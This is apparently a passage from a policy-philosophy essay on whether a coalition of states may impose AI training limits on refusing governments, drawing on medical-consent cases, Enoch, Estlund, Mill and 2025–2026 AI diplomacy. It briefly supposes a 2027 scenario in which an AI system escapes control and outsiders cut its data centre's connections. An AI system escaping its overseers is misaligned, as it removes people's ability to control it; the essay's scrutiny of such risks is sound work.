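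A country that hid its AI chips after a coalition threatened to seize them would be doing roughly what Catherine did when she ran. The coalition should treat this as further evidence of refusal, not as proof that the government had become irrational. If her father was right about why she died, the case also illustrates a risk of forced rescue. After being coerced once, a government might hide its next AI accident instead of asking for help.

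### The card in Georgette Malette's purse

Catherine was awake and objecting when Vega overruled her, but the patient in *Malette v. Shulman*, decided by the Ontario Court of Appeal in 1990, had refused in advance. In June 1979, Georgette Malette, 57, arrived unconscious and bleeding at a hospital in northern Ontario after a road accident that killed her husband. A nurse found a card in her purse that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness. Malette had signed the card, but it was undated and unwitnessed. In it, she refused blood "under any circumstances" but accepted substitutes such as saline solution.

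David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew what was on the card. When Malette's condition worsened, he gave her blood anyway, and he continued after her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered, sued him and won $20,000. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and in good faith and may well have saved her life, but still held him liable.

Shulman argued that he could not tell whether Malette still held her faith, whether her family had pressed her to sign, or whether she would have changed her mind if told she might die. The Court of Appeal dismissed these doubts as speculation unsupported by the evidence. It called her instructions "clear, precise and unequivocal" and held that a refusal made before an emergency binds a doctor as much as one made during it. By this reasoning, a coalition that stopped a training run against a government's explicit refusal could not claim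 presumed consent, even if the run later proved to have been dangerous.

### Cindy Werth's forms

A year later, the Michigan Court of Appeals reached a different result in *Werth v. Taylor* (1991). Cindy Werth, a Jehovah's Witness who was expecting twins, signed a form refusing blood transfusions about two months before her due date. Her husband Donald signed another when she entered the hospital in May 1986. She bled after the birth, and a doctor, Cheryl Parsons, proposed a minor operation to scrape the lining of her womb.

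Parsons asked the couple whether they would refuse blood even if Cindy were dying. Donald testified that their answer was still no, but that Parsons had asked in a joking way and had assured them the operation was routine. Parsons remembered Donald asking "Do you think it's that bad?" and called his response "wishy-washy".

Cindy kept bleeding under anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist, Michael Taylor, decided she needed blood to survive. When Parsons told him about Cindy's religion, Taylor replied with something like "that may be, but she needs the blood." The couple sued him for battery and lost without a trial. The judges held that her refusals were "not contemporaneous or informed", because she had refused when death did not seem possible.

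The judges called their holding narrow, but it would be very broad if applied literally. An unconscious patient can never refuse at the moment of treatment, so a rule requiring a contemporaneous refusal would make every card like Malette's worthless. The decision is easier to defend on the ground that Cindy had refused blood for a routine operation and had never seriously considered whether to die rather than accept it. Even this is doubtful, because Donald testified that they would have refused anyway.

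### What makes a refusal count

The three cases suggest four tests for a refusal:

- It is specific. Malette's card ruled out one well-known treatment and listed others that she would accept, so Shulman knew what he could still do.
- It is informed. The Michigan judges required the patient to know that her life was at stake. The Ontario court left open whether a refusal has to be informed at all, but held that Shulman could not disregard the card merely because he had had no chance to advise Malette.
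- It is current. In Ontario this means that there is no real evidence of a change of mind. The patient does not have to repeat the refusal when the emergency comes.
- It comes from someone entitled to make it. Malette's own card decided her case, and the court treated her daughter's objection only as confirmation of it. For a state, the president, prime minister or foreign minister can normally speak.

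A refusal that fails one of these tests may still be good evidence of what the patient wants. The Massachusetts court quoted a comment on § 892D of the Restatement, which says a doctor may not act if he knows, or could infer from "past refusals or other circumstances", that the patient would not consent. Cindy Werth had a strong case under that wording, because two signed forms and a devout faith are good reasons to expect a refusal. The Michigan judges asked only whether she had made a binding refusal, found that she had not, and treated her consent as implied.

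Premise 5 follows the Restatement, so a coalition that relies on this premise has to consider everything it knows about what a country would say, including statements too vague or too old to be binding.

### Why the doctor may not wait

The LSU Law Center describes a rare abuse of the emergency exception, in which a doctor who disagrees with a patient's refusal waits until she passes out and then treats her as an emergency. It says this is battery. The exception exists for patients whose decision nobody knows. A patient who refuses blood has already decided what should happen if she bleeds, and passing out does not change her decision. If doctors could wait, a refusal would stop protecting a patient once she was too ill to repeat it.

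A doctor who wants to contest a refusal should go to court when the patient makes it, while the patient can still respond. The hospital in *Norwood Hospital v. Munoz* (1991) did this when a Jehovah's Witness with a bleeding ulcer refused blood. Her bleeding had stopped but could have started again. On the day the hospital applied, a judge allowed transfusions if a haemorrhage severely threatened her life, and appointed someone to represent her five-year-old son. The judge held a full hearing the next day, and Massachusetts's highest court eventually upheld her right to refuse.

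If a country refuses, the coalition should likewise take the refusal to a tribunal at once. The coalition must not wait for a coup or a power cut and then claim that nobody was available to ask.

In the earlier example of a training run in 2027, whether the coalition can presume consent depends on how a refusal is worded. The coalition wrote to the government in March, and in November the system escaped and nobody answered the telephone. Suppose the government had replied in April that it rejected any ceiling on the size of training runs. That reply does not cover an escape, and few governments would want an escaped system to spread, so the coalition could still presume consent to cutting the data centre's connections. But suppose the government had written that it refused foreign interference even after an escape, because it had its own shutdown team. Then it would have foreseen this emergency,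 as Malette foresaw hers, and the coalition would need a justification other than presumed consent.

### What governments have refused since 2025

In February 2025 about sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement was not binding and set no limit on how powerful AI could become. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes Vice President J.D. Vance as using the Paris summit to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Since Britain wanted a text that did more, a missing signature alone shows little about what a government would accept.

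Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has made much of the American case against global rules. At the United Nations in September 2025, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he repeated that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI and argued that governance "must be local". He criticised policy that focuses on "speculative risks" but supported national legislation to protect children and workers.

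The United States took a similar position in a 2025 statement to the UN's disarmament committee. It called efforts to control AI through global bodies counterproductive and insisted on national sovereignty, but also offered to "engage with countries" directly.

The UN votes concerned much weaker measures than a halt. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss AI governance. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* describes how this was done by consensus, without a vote. The panel reviews research and publishes an annual report, but it has no power to restrict anyone's AI.

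In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the forty members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of reservations about a Russian nominee. Russia, China and American allies in Europe voted in favour, according to Newsday.

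President Trump's statements changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Ten days later, as Xi Jinping visited the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as continued opposition to guardrails. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI (Washington Examiner). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

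While Trump rejected AI guardrails in public, his government was negotiating with China, and the two countries had held a first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After the September summit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

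The US and Chinese accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. Trump said the two countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said they should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The leaders discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before they met.

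US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi both wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent can't speak for China, so his account is weak evidence of what China has accepted.

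### Which objections defeat the presumption?

When Trump called the danger a hoax in September, he did not refuse any particular rule. But a patient who insists that she is healthy gives her doctor good reason to expect that she would decline an operation. In the same way, Trump's remark was enough, while it stood, to defeat any presumption that his government would accept a precautionary ceiling on training runs. It is much weaker evidence that his government would refuse a rescue. If an AI system had visibly escaped, the government could no longer have believed that the danger was a hoax, and it might well have wanted help. Trump's disbelief did not make him incapable of deciding, for the same reasons that applied to Starson and Thirumalesh.

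If a country objects to a rule, a coalition can no longer presume its consent to that rule or to others that are plainly similar. The American vote in February concerned a panel of scientists, so a coalition cannot treat it as a refusal of a ceiling on computing power. No government appears to have answered a formal proposal for a ceiling like the one in the 2025 draft, which is still a private research institute's proposal.

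Trump's opposition to "any form of robust regulation" comes closest to such an answer. It is less precise than Malette's card, but a worldwide ceiling enforced by inspectors would clearly be robust regulation. Trump is also entitled to speak for the United States, and after months of talks on the subject, it would be hard to argue that he was uninformed. The evidence that his refusal is current is mixed, because he accepted some guardrails in the same month. A coalition would therefore have good reason to expect a refusal of the draft's ceiling, but no clear evidence either way about milder limits. It could ask again, as a doctor would if a conscious patient had given mixed answers.

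China has criticised American export controls on semiconductors, which it argues hold back its companies, as The Business Times reported in September. A coalition therefore cannot presume from Xi's support for human control of AI that China would accept a chip embargo.

Rejecting an international regulator is the most damaging objection a government can make to an imposed rule. The coalition needs to presume consent to enforcement by outsiders, and a government that insists on national sovereignty has objected to exactly that, whatever it thinks of the ceiling. It could still adopt the same ceiling in its own law, just as a patient who refuses one surgeon could accept another. The American statements of 2025 and 2026 meet all four tests on this point. They are explicit, officials entitled to speak for the country made them repeatedly, and the president's later remarks about guardrails did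 not withdraw them.

These statements also indicate what the United States might accept, much as Malette's card listed saline solution as a treatment she would accept. The United States has offered to deal with other countries directly and has agreed to an incident channel with China. A coalition that respected the refusal would start with these two options. The 2025 draft also has a practical problem, because it would put two countries in charge of enforcement and one of them is the United States, whose government has the clearest objection on record.

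Silence is poor evidence of consent, though it is not a refusal either. The United States let the UN panel be created without a vote in August 2025 but registered a "strong objection" six months later, so its silence had not meant agreement. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that a state's failure to react may be evidence that it accepts a rule as customary law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

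### Countries that nobody has asked

Of the General Assembly's 193 members, 72 cast no recorded vote on the scientific panel in February 2026. Some were probably absent, and a country too far behind on its UN dues can lose its vote. The missing votes don't show what these countries think about a ceiling on training runs.

Other countries have asked for a part in making AI rules. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for international frameworks that give those countries a fair part in "shaping the future of AI governance". Iran asked that developing countries be heard. Neither country rejected limits on AI, and both may well want some. But the 2025 draft would at first leave control to the United States and China, and developing countries that have asked to help write the rules would have good reason to decline rules written without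 them. The Restatement's comment covers "other circumstances" of this kind.

Premise 5 holds best for a country that has made no statement, but the coalition could usually write to that country's government and ask. It should ask separately whether the government thinks an AI catastrophe is possible, whether it would accept a ceiling on training runs, whether foreign inspectors could enforce that ceiling, and whether other states could interrupt a run that had escaped control if nobody in the country could be reached. The questions should be separate because a government might well refuse the inspectors but accept the interruption. The coalition would then have actual consent for that emergency and would not need to presume it.

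## Can hypothetical consent outweigh an actual refusal?

Even if defenders of imposed AI rules accept that a country has refused, they can still argue that it would agree if it understood the danger. This argument appeals to hypothetical consent, the claim that someone would have agreed under stated conditions, such as being conscious, informed or rational. It goes further than a doctor's presumed consent because people also use it when someone is saying no.

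### The traveller at the bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic example. A man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

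David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, adapts Mill's bridge case so that the traveller shares no language with the person who knows the bridge is unsafe, and an interpreter will take too long to arrive. The traveller refuses to be stopped, and the other person holds him back anyway. This goes against the traveller's wish to cross but fits his aim of reaching the far side alive. Enoch suggests that hypothetical consent, which Mill did not mention, may explain why the restraint is permissible, since the traveller would have agreed to it or changed his plans had he known about the bridge.

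The bridge example is more useful to a defender of imposed rules than the example of the unconscious patient, because the traveller, like an objecting government, is awake, able to decide and openly unwilling. The defender can say that such a government wants prosperity and security, not extinction, and that a halt would serve those aims even though the government opposes it.

Mill limited the example in his next sentence, however. If the bridge is not certain to give way, he thought, only the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are all probabilities, so by Mill's standard a coalition that wanted to protect a country from itself could only warn it. But Mill was discussing a danger to the traveller alone, and a country that builds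 superintelligence also endangers others.

The restraint in Enoch's version also ends naturally when the interpreter arrives. Once the traveller has heard the warning, he might answer that he has inspected the bridge and it is sound, or that it could well collapse but he is going because his daughter is on the other side.

Suppose two states refuse a ceiling on training runs for different reasons. The coalition puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. The sceptical state, from the earlier example, has a panel of scientists who put the chance at one in a thousand, and it says it would stop if it thought the chance was above 1 percent. The risk-taking state accepts the coalition's figure but goes ahead because it expects superintelligence to cure most diseases.

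### A hypothetical contract is no contract

In 1975 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin published an objection to arguments of this kind. He was responding to John Rawls, who had asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, no court should force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

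Hypothetical consent does not replace actual consent, even when it is informed. A defender of imposed rules may object that the owner was ignorant on Monday, whereas the rules rest on what a country would accept if it knew more. But suppose the painting is a fake, and the owner would gladly take $100 if he knew. It is still his, and the buyer may not take it from his wall and leave the money. Similarly, a state that would have ratified a treaty after reading one more report has not ratified it, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention it has no obligations under that treaty.

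Enoch argues that the objection seems so strong because giving consent is the use of a power, such as an owner's power to let someone else use their property, and a power normally has its effect only when someone uses it. Similarly, hypothetical water does not quench anyone's thirst. He thinks the objection succeeds in some cases and fails in others, depending on why actual consent matters. Thirsty people want water to drink, so only real water will do. If people sometimes want consent for a purpose that hypothetical consent can also serve, the comparison with water fails in those cases.

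### Do the reasons do all the work?

Another objection is that hypothetical consent is superfluous. If a patient would consent to a transfusion because it would save her life, the doctor can simply say that it would save her life. Enoch sets this out as what he calls the Transitivity Argument, which for the transfusion runs as follows:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
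2. The patient would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B holds in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore the doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore the patient's hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

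If this is right, a coalition does not strengthen its case for the ceiling by claiming that the sceptical state would agree to it to save its people's lives. The case depends on whether saving those lives justifies imposing the ceiling, and mentioning consent only makes the coercion sound friendlier.

Enoch grants the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares it with an argument about chemistry. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and several different structures can make a substance soluble. If a biologist wants to know why a substance spreads through an organism, "because it is soluble" may be a better explanation than a description of its structure, since any other soluble structure would have done the same. Solubility therefore helps to explain the spread even though it depends on physical structure.

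Hypothetical consent could work in a similar way. The patient might have agreed out of fear of death, love of life, blind obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whenever she would have agreed, for whatever reason, and roughly only then, her hypothetical agreement matters rather than the reason behind it. Love of life is a reason for her to accept the blood, but the doctor's permission to give it may depend only on the fact that she would have accepted.

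This reply leaves open the possibility that hypothetical consent matters, without proving that it does. How strong that possibility is depends on the condition under which the person would consent. Enoch thinks that "if she were conscious" and "if he knew about the bridge" may well withstand the argument. "If he were rational" is less likely to, at least when being rational means responding to good reasons, because the question is then about the reasons for consenting rather than the person's consent. A coalition should therefore avoid claiming that a country would agree if it were rational, since this would probably mean only that the country ought to agree.

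"If it were informed" is a safer condition, but it is hard to apply when people dispute the facts. The traveller lacks a fact that anyone could check by examining the bridge, whereas the sceptical state has read the same research as the coalition and drawn a different conclusion. Saying that the state would agree if it understood the danger therefore means only that it would agree if it shared the coalition's estimate. The state can reply, with equal truth, that the coalition would drop the ceiling if it shared the state's estimate. If "informed" means only that a state has considered all the available evidence, then the sceptical state is already informed and still refuses.

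The coalition would have a better case if it had evidence that the state had not seen, such as the internal data that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. But it could then show the state that evidence and ask again, as the interpreter does at the bridge.

### Enoch's five patients

To find out when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch compares five patients who need a blood transfusion. Two object because they are Christian Scientists, and two others have a severe fear of needles.

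| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unconscious patient | Would accept it | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Unconscious needle-anxious patient | Would refuse out of fear | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse out of faith | More troubling than treating either of the other unconscious patients, and possibly wrong |
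| Conscious needle-anxious patient | Refuses out of fear | Possibly permissible, but he is not sure |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses out of faith | More troubling than treating the conscious needle-anxious patient, and possibly wrong |

The unconscious anxious patient and the unconscious Christian Scientist would both have refused treatment, yet Enoch finds it much easier to justify treating the anxious one. This is surprising if all that matters is what the patients would have said. Asking what they would want if they were rational does not explain the difference either. Enoch supposes that, if fully rational, the anxious patient would lose the fear and the Christian Scientist would lose the faith, and the two cases still seem different.

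Enoch explains the difference between the two refusals with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. The anxious patient does not want the needle, but he may also wish that fear did not control him. The Christian Scientist does not want the blood, and she also wants to be guided by her faith, which is part of who she takes herself to be. Giving her the transfusion is, in Enoch's words, an "assault on her very self", whereas giving it to the anxious patient frustrates a desire that he may not endorse.

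Enoch's ethical standard is looser than the legal one. A doctor who knew that the unconscious patient feared needles would have reason to believe the patient would decline, so § 892D of the Restatement would apparently not protect the doctor. A coalition that relied on Enoch to set aside a government's superficial objections could not also claim the authority of the emergency doctrine.

Deep commitments cannot be the whole explanation, because people also object to interference with things that matter little to them. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He has no deep commitment to salt, but it is his body and his dinner, and once he insists, she should let him have the salt.

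He concludes that respect for a person's autonomy involves two separate concerns. The first, which he calls nonalienation, is that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments. The second, which he calls sovereignty, is that a person should have the final say on certain matters. (This is not the legal sovereignty of states.) Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the first concern, because treating an unconscious woman as she would want, given her beliefs, respects those beliefs. It can't satisfy the second, because if the decision about the salt belongs to Enoch and he has made it, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant.

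This explains the pattern in the table. The unconscious patients are not deciding anything, so their final say is not at stake in the same way, and only the Christian Scientist among them has a deep commitment against the treatment. The conscious anxious patient and the conscious Christian Scientist have both made decisions that others should respect, and the Christian Scientist's decision also rests on a deep commitment.

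Respecting a person's final say allows a little guesswork about what they decided. If a composer seems to have written a wrong note, an editor who corrects it may be respecting her decision about how the piece should go. But if she insists that the note is right, an editor who changes it is overruling her, even if he does so to serve her deeper musical commitments.

A harder example is a Christian Scientist who is sincerely committed to his faith but, facing death, gives in and asks for a blood transfusion. Enoch thinks doctors should give it to him, but is not certain whether this is because the man has the final say or simply because he has excellent reasons to live. If it is because he has the final say, the same principle would protect a country whose government acted against the country's own traditions. Suppose a country's constitution required caution with dangerous technology and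 its government built a superintelligence anyway. The country's courts could enforce the constitution, but a foreign coalition would have no standing to do so.

### Why Enoch thinks the idea fails in politics

Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* notes that most people have never consented to their state's authority, which has led some philosophers to argue that they would consent if they were rational. Enoch considers such accounts "hopeless". He thinks political liberty is largely about who gets to decide. If a real disagreement ends in an impasse and one side coerces the other, he thinks it would be "entirely ludicrous" for the winners to say that the losers' liberty is intact because the policy fits the losers' deeper commitments. He grants that such a fit counts in a policy's favour, but argues that a dictatorship that governed entirely in line with its subjects' deep commitments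 would still be a dictatorship, because they would have no say.

Enoch's verdict concerns individual people and may not apply to states. A state does not have a life to run in the sense that a person does, so its claim to the final say has to come from something else, most plausibly from the people it governs.

In a democracy, that is enough for the same verdict to apply. When a coalition overrules the government, it takes a decision that people had some influence over and gives it to foreign officials they have no influence over. Someone who voted against a tax in their own country at least had a vote, whereas a country outside the coalition would have no vote on the ceiling under the 2025 draft agreement.

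Overruling a dictator takes less away from the people, but it still does not give them the final say. A coalition could still argue that it was serving their deep commitment to staying alive. Evidence of what they would choose would support that argument and, in Enoch's terms, reduce the worry about alienation, but it would not reduce the worry about who decides.

Enoch adds a practical warning that we may not want a state to decide which of its citizens' commitments are deep and which are superficial. Rival states would be even less reliable judges of each other's citizens. American officials would have an interest in finding that the Chinese people, deep down, want China to stop first, and Chinese officials in finding the opposite.

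The best objection to extending Enoch's verdict to states is that nobody has the final say over everything. Enoch may salt his own food, but not a pot the whole family will eat from. A training run that could kill people in every country is more like the shared pot. This is a good reply to a government that says its data centres are nobody else's business. But the daughter who guards the pot does not have to claim that her father would agree if he understood. She can point out that other people have to eat from it, which would be just as good a reason if he would never agree.

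### Estlund's void refusals

The philosopher David Estlund offers the most serious alternative to Enoch's view, because he thinks that some refusals do not count. *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (Estlund, 2005) begins with an asymmetry in the usual view of consent. On that view, consent has to meet certain standards, which is why an agreement made at gunpoint is void. Refusal does not have to meet any, so a person who does not consent to another's authority is free of it, however bad their reasons.

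Estlund argues that if morality can make consent void, it may be able to make a refusal void as well. Most people think that a sincere agreement to become a slave would be void on moral grounds. Someone could object that the standards for consent only ensure that it expresses what a person really wants, and so give no reason to set aside a sincere refusal. Estlund replies that anyone who holds this view would have to accept that a person can become a slave by sincerely agreeing to it.

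He calls the resulting theory normative consent. If it would be wrong for a person to refuse to accept someone's authority, that person is under the authority just as if they had accepted it. By authority he means the moral power to give someone a duty by telling them to do something.

Estlund's main example is a plane crash in which a flight attendant, trying to help the injured, tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Joe refuses, and Estlund expects readers to agree that this is wrong. If authority always requires actual consent, Joe escapes the duty to obey her only because he behaved badly. Estlund finds this hard to believe and concludes that Joe's refusal is void.

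The attendant has authority in the full sense, because Joe has a duty to obey at least some of her mistaken instructions. If she tells him to fetch bandages and he rightly thinks that finding fresh water should come first, he should normally still fetch the bandages. This kind of authority would be useful to a coalition, because no ceiling on training runs will be exactly right. A state under the coalition's authority could not ignore the ceiling just because a slightly higher one would have been better.

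Normative consent would also avoid several of the coalition's earlier problems, because it applies to people who are awake, able to decide and openly opposed. It may even apply to people nobody has asked. Estlund argues that if a person's refusal would have been void, offering them a choice would have made no difference to their duties, so they are bound without the offer. But a coalition would often need to ask anyway, because it can't tell whether a country would be wrong to refuse until it has heard the country's reasons.

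### Sreenivasan's criticism and Estlund's reply

In a 2009 article on Estlund, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objected that the underlying reasons alone explain the duty to obey. Enoch cites him among others who make this objection. In the plane crash example, Joe is wrong to refuse because people are hurt and the attendant knows how to help them. Those same facts seem to explain why he should obey her, and mentioning the consent he should have given adds nothing. Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to this objection because it relies on what Joe ought to choose rather than what he would choose, and what he ought to choose depends entirely on the reasons.

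Estlund had anticipated the objection and replies that it confuses whether anyone already has authority over Joe with whether it would be wrong for Joe to refuse a new authority. Joe can ask the second question even if he is sure that nobody has authority over him yet. Estlund holds that the facts about the crash are a sufficient moral basis for a duty to consent, and that this duty is a sufficient moral basis for the attendant's authority. He denies that it follows that the facts about the crash are a sufficient basis for her authority on their own. In the Transitivity Argument, he rejects step 3, which Enoch accepts.

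Estlund supports this by contrasting two important tasks. Suppose that one religion is true and that a temple to its god would be very valuable. Strangers would still have no duty to obey a believer who ordered them to help build it. But they may well have a duty to obey someone who is organising the rescue of a drowning swimmer. Both tasks are important, so importance can't explain the difference. He explains it by arguing that it would be wrong to refuse the rescuer's authority but not the temple builder's.

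This shows that importance is not enough, but it does not fully answer Sreenivasan. A critic can still reply that refusing the rescuer would be wrong partly because the swimmer's life is at stake and the rescuer is asking for little, and that those facts could also explain the duty to obey. Estlund allows that authority may sometimes have other sources, but he thinks critics must show that another source is present in every case where refusing would be wrong.

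William Edmundson (2011) objects instead that normative consent keeps too few of the virtues of everyday consent to justify political obligation. For one thing, it plainly doesn't require the person it binds to be willing. Joe has agreed to nothing, so describing his duty in terms of consent is at least misleading.

This dispute might not matter to a coalition. If Estlund is right, the refusing state has a duty to obey because it should have consented, and it may have the same duty because of the danger itself if Sreenivasan is right. But the coalition still needs to know what a void refusal would allow it to do, and Estlund's answer to that is cautious.

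### What a void refusal permits

Estlund thinks that only some wrongful refusals are void. Suppose a friend who has often lent you a car asks to borrow yours, which you are not using, to go to the cinema. Refusing may be wrong, but your friend is still not allowed to take the car. A wrongful refusal of sex is also fully binding. By contrast, if a flatmate never allows you to play the stereo, the refusals eventually become void and you may play it.

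Estlund admits that he does not know exactly where the line falls. He notes that treating the refusal as void in the cases of sex and the car would let one person interfere with another's body or property, whereas playing the stereo interferes with neither. Treating a wrongful refusal to accept an authority as void only leaves the person who refused with a duty to obey, and "does not permit anyone to do anything". *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008), which develops the theory, adds that a wrongful refusal does not by itself justify coercion, because people have a right to make some wrong choices without interference. Estlund therefore accepts that authority can exist without a right to enforce it.

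Normative consent could therefore show that a state has a duty to respect a ceiling on training runs without showing that anyone may enforce it. Seizing chips or sabotaging a data centre interferes with the state's property, as taking the car does. Trade measures that hurt the state without touching its territory are perhaps closer to playing the stereo, although many of them never needed its consent. Estlund's theory is least helpful for the forceful measures in the 2025 draft, which need justification most.

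In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, Saunders uses normative consent to argue that hospitals can take organs from people who never opted out, even though some of them would not have consented. But an opt-out system lets anyone refuse by registering an objection, so this use of the theory provides no example of doctors overriding a person who has said no.

### The sceptical state and the risk-taking state

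Enoch and Estlund would disagree about which of the two imaginary states a coalition could more easily justify restraining. Enoch's concern for deep commitments supports restraining the sceptical state, while Estlund's theory is more likely to support restraining the risk-taking one.

The sceptical state shares the coalition's main aim. It has said that it would stop if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 percent, so if the coalition is right that the chance is 10 percent, the ceiling serves the state's stated commitments. Imposing it would be less of an affront than imposing it on a state that wanted to take the risk. Enoch allows that something can make an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible, and this may be such a case. But the sceptical state resembles the composer who stands beside the editor and insists that the note is correct. The coalition may believe that it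 is serving the state's aims, but it can't say that it is following the state's decision.

Estlund's theory is hard to apply to the sceptical state, because it is not clear that the state's refusal was wrong. Suppose Joe had carefully checked the cabin and honestly concluded that nobody was hurt. He would be mistaken, but most people would hesitate to say that he acted wrongly in refusing to take orders. A state that had commissioned a serious study could defend its refusal in the same way, unlike one that had refused to look at the evidence. Some philosophers think that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts, not on what the person could have known. On that view the state's refusal might be void, but to show this the coalition would have to establish that the danger is real, which the state disputes.

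The risk-taking state already accepts the coalition's estimate, so the claim that it would agree if it understood the danger is false. Its decision may even be reasonable by its own standards, since a 10 percent risk is far below the limit in Bostrom's simplest model. The coalition could obtain this state's hypothetical consent only by imagining it with different values, and the consent would then belong to a different state. If its people endorse the gamble, the state is most like the conscious Christian Scientist, and both of Enoch's concerns apply. If its officials hate the race and continue only because they are afraid of losing it, they are more like the patient with a fear of needles. Overriding them would be less troubling, but it would still override an actual refusal.

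Estlund's theory counts more strongly against this state, because the state knowingly exposes people in other countries to a one in ten chance of death without asking them. The state could answer that its cures would reach those people too, and that a halt would also lead to deaths. Whether it is wrong to refuse then depends on how one weighs extinction against ordinary mortality. The theory of void refusals does not settle this, but many people would think that no government may gamble with other people's lives in this way.

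Even if the risk-taking state is wrong to continue, it may not be wrong to reject this coalition's authority. Estlund's flight attendant has training that the passengers lack, and she gains nothing from being obeyed. Joe should help the injured, but he would have good reason to refuse orders from another passenger who planned to get his own luggage out first. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would give the orders, and a freeze would protect their lead over everyone else. A state could therefore accept that it has a duty to stop and still insist on inspectors from countries with no lead to protect.

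## Would the people concerned agree, if asked before or afterwards?

A doctor who presumes consent is predicting what the patient would say. Researchers can test this prediction by asking ordinary people, though they cannot test a claim about what a fully rational patient would choose. A coalition would be making the same kind of prediction about millions of people if it claimed that the population of an objecting state would welcome a halt on AI. It could survey them before acting, or ask them afterwards whether they approved.

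### How often the presumption is right

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug, a treatment called thrombolysis, which improves the chance of a good recovery but sometimes causes dangerous bleeding. Some critics argued that doctors should not presume consent to thrombolysis, because weighing those outcomes is deeply personal.

In *Inability to consent does not diminish the desirability of stroke thrombolysis*, Chiong and colleagues (2014) asked 2,154 American adults aged 50 or over to imagine having either a stroke treatable with a clot-dissolving drug or a cardiac arrest treatable with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They asked some participants whether they would want the treatment, and others whether they would want it even if nobody could obtain their consent.

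| Treatment | Wanted it when asked directly | Wanted it even if unable to consent |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombolysis after a stroke | 76.2 percent | 78.1 percent |
| CPR after a cardiac arrest | 75.9 percent | 83.6 percent |

In *Testing the presumption of consent to emergency treatment for acute ischemic stroke* (2014), researchers randomly assigned 1,100 adults to read about either a stroke treatable with a drug or a cardiac arrest treatable with CPR. Participants were no less willing to have the drug if they could not consent, and they were more willing to have CPR if they could not. About as many wanted the drug as wanted CPR, according to Healio's *Study tested presumption of consent to emergency treatment for acute ischemic stroke* (2014). Doctors routinely presume consent to CPR, so the similar support for the drug is a good reason to presume consent to it as well.

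More than a fifth of the participants in the larger survey still did not want the drug. Participants with more confidence in the medical system were more likely to want it, which suggests that presuming consent is less safe when people distrust whoever is acting.

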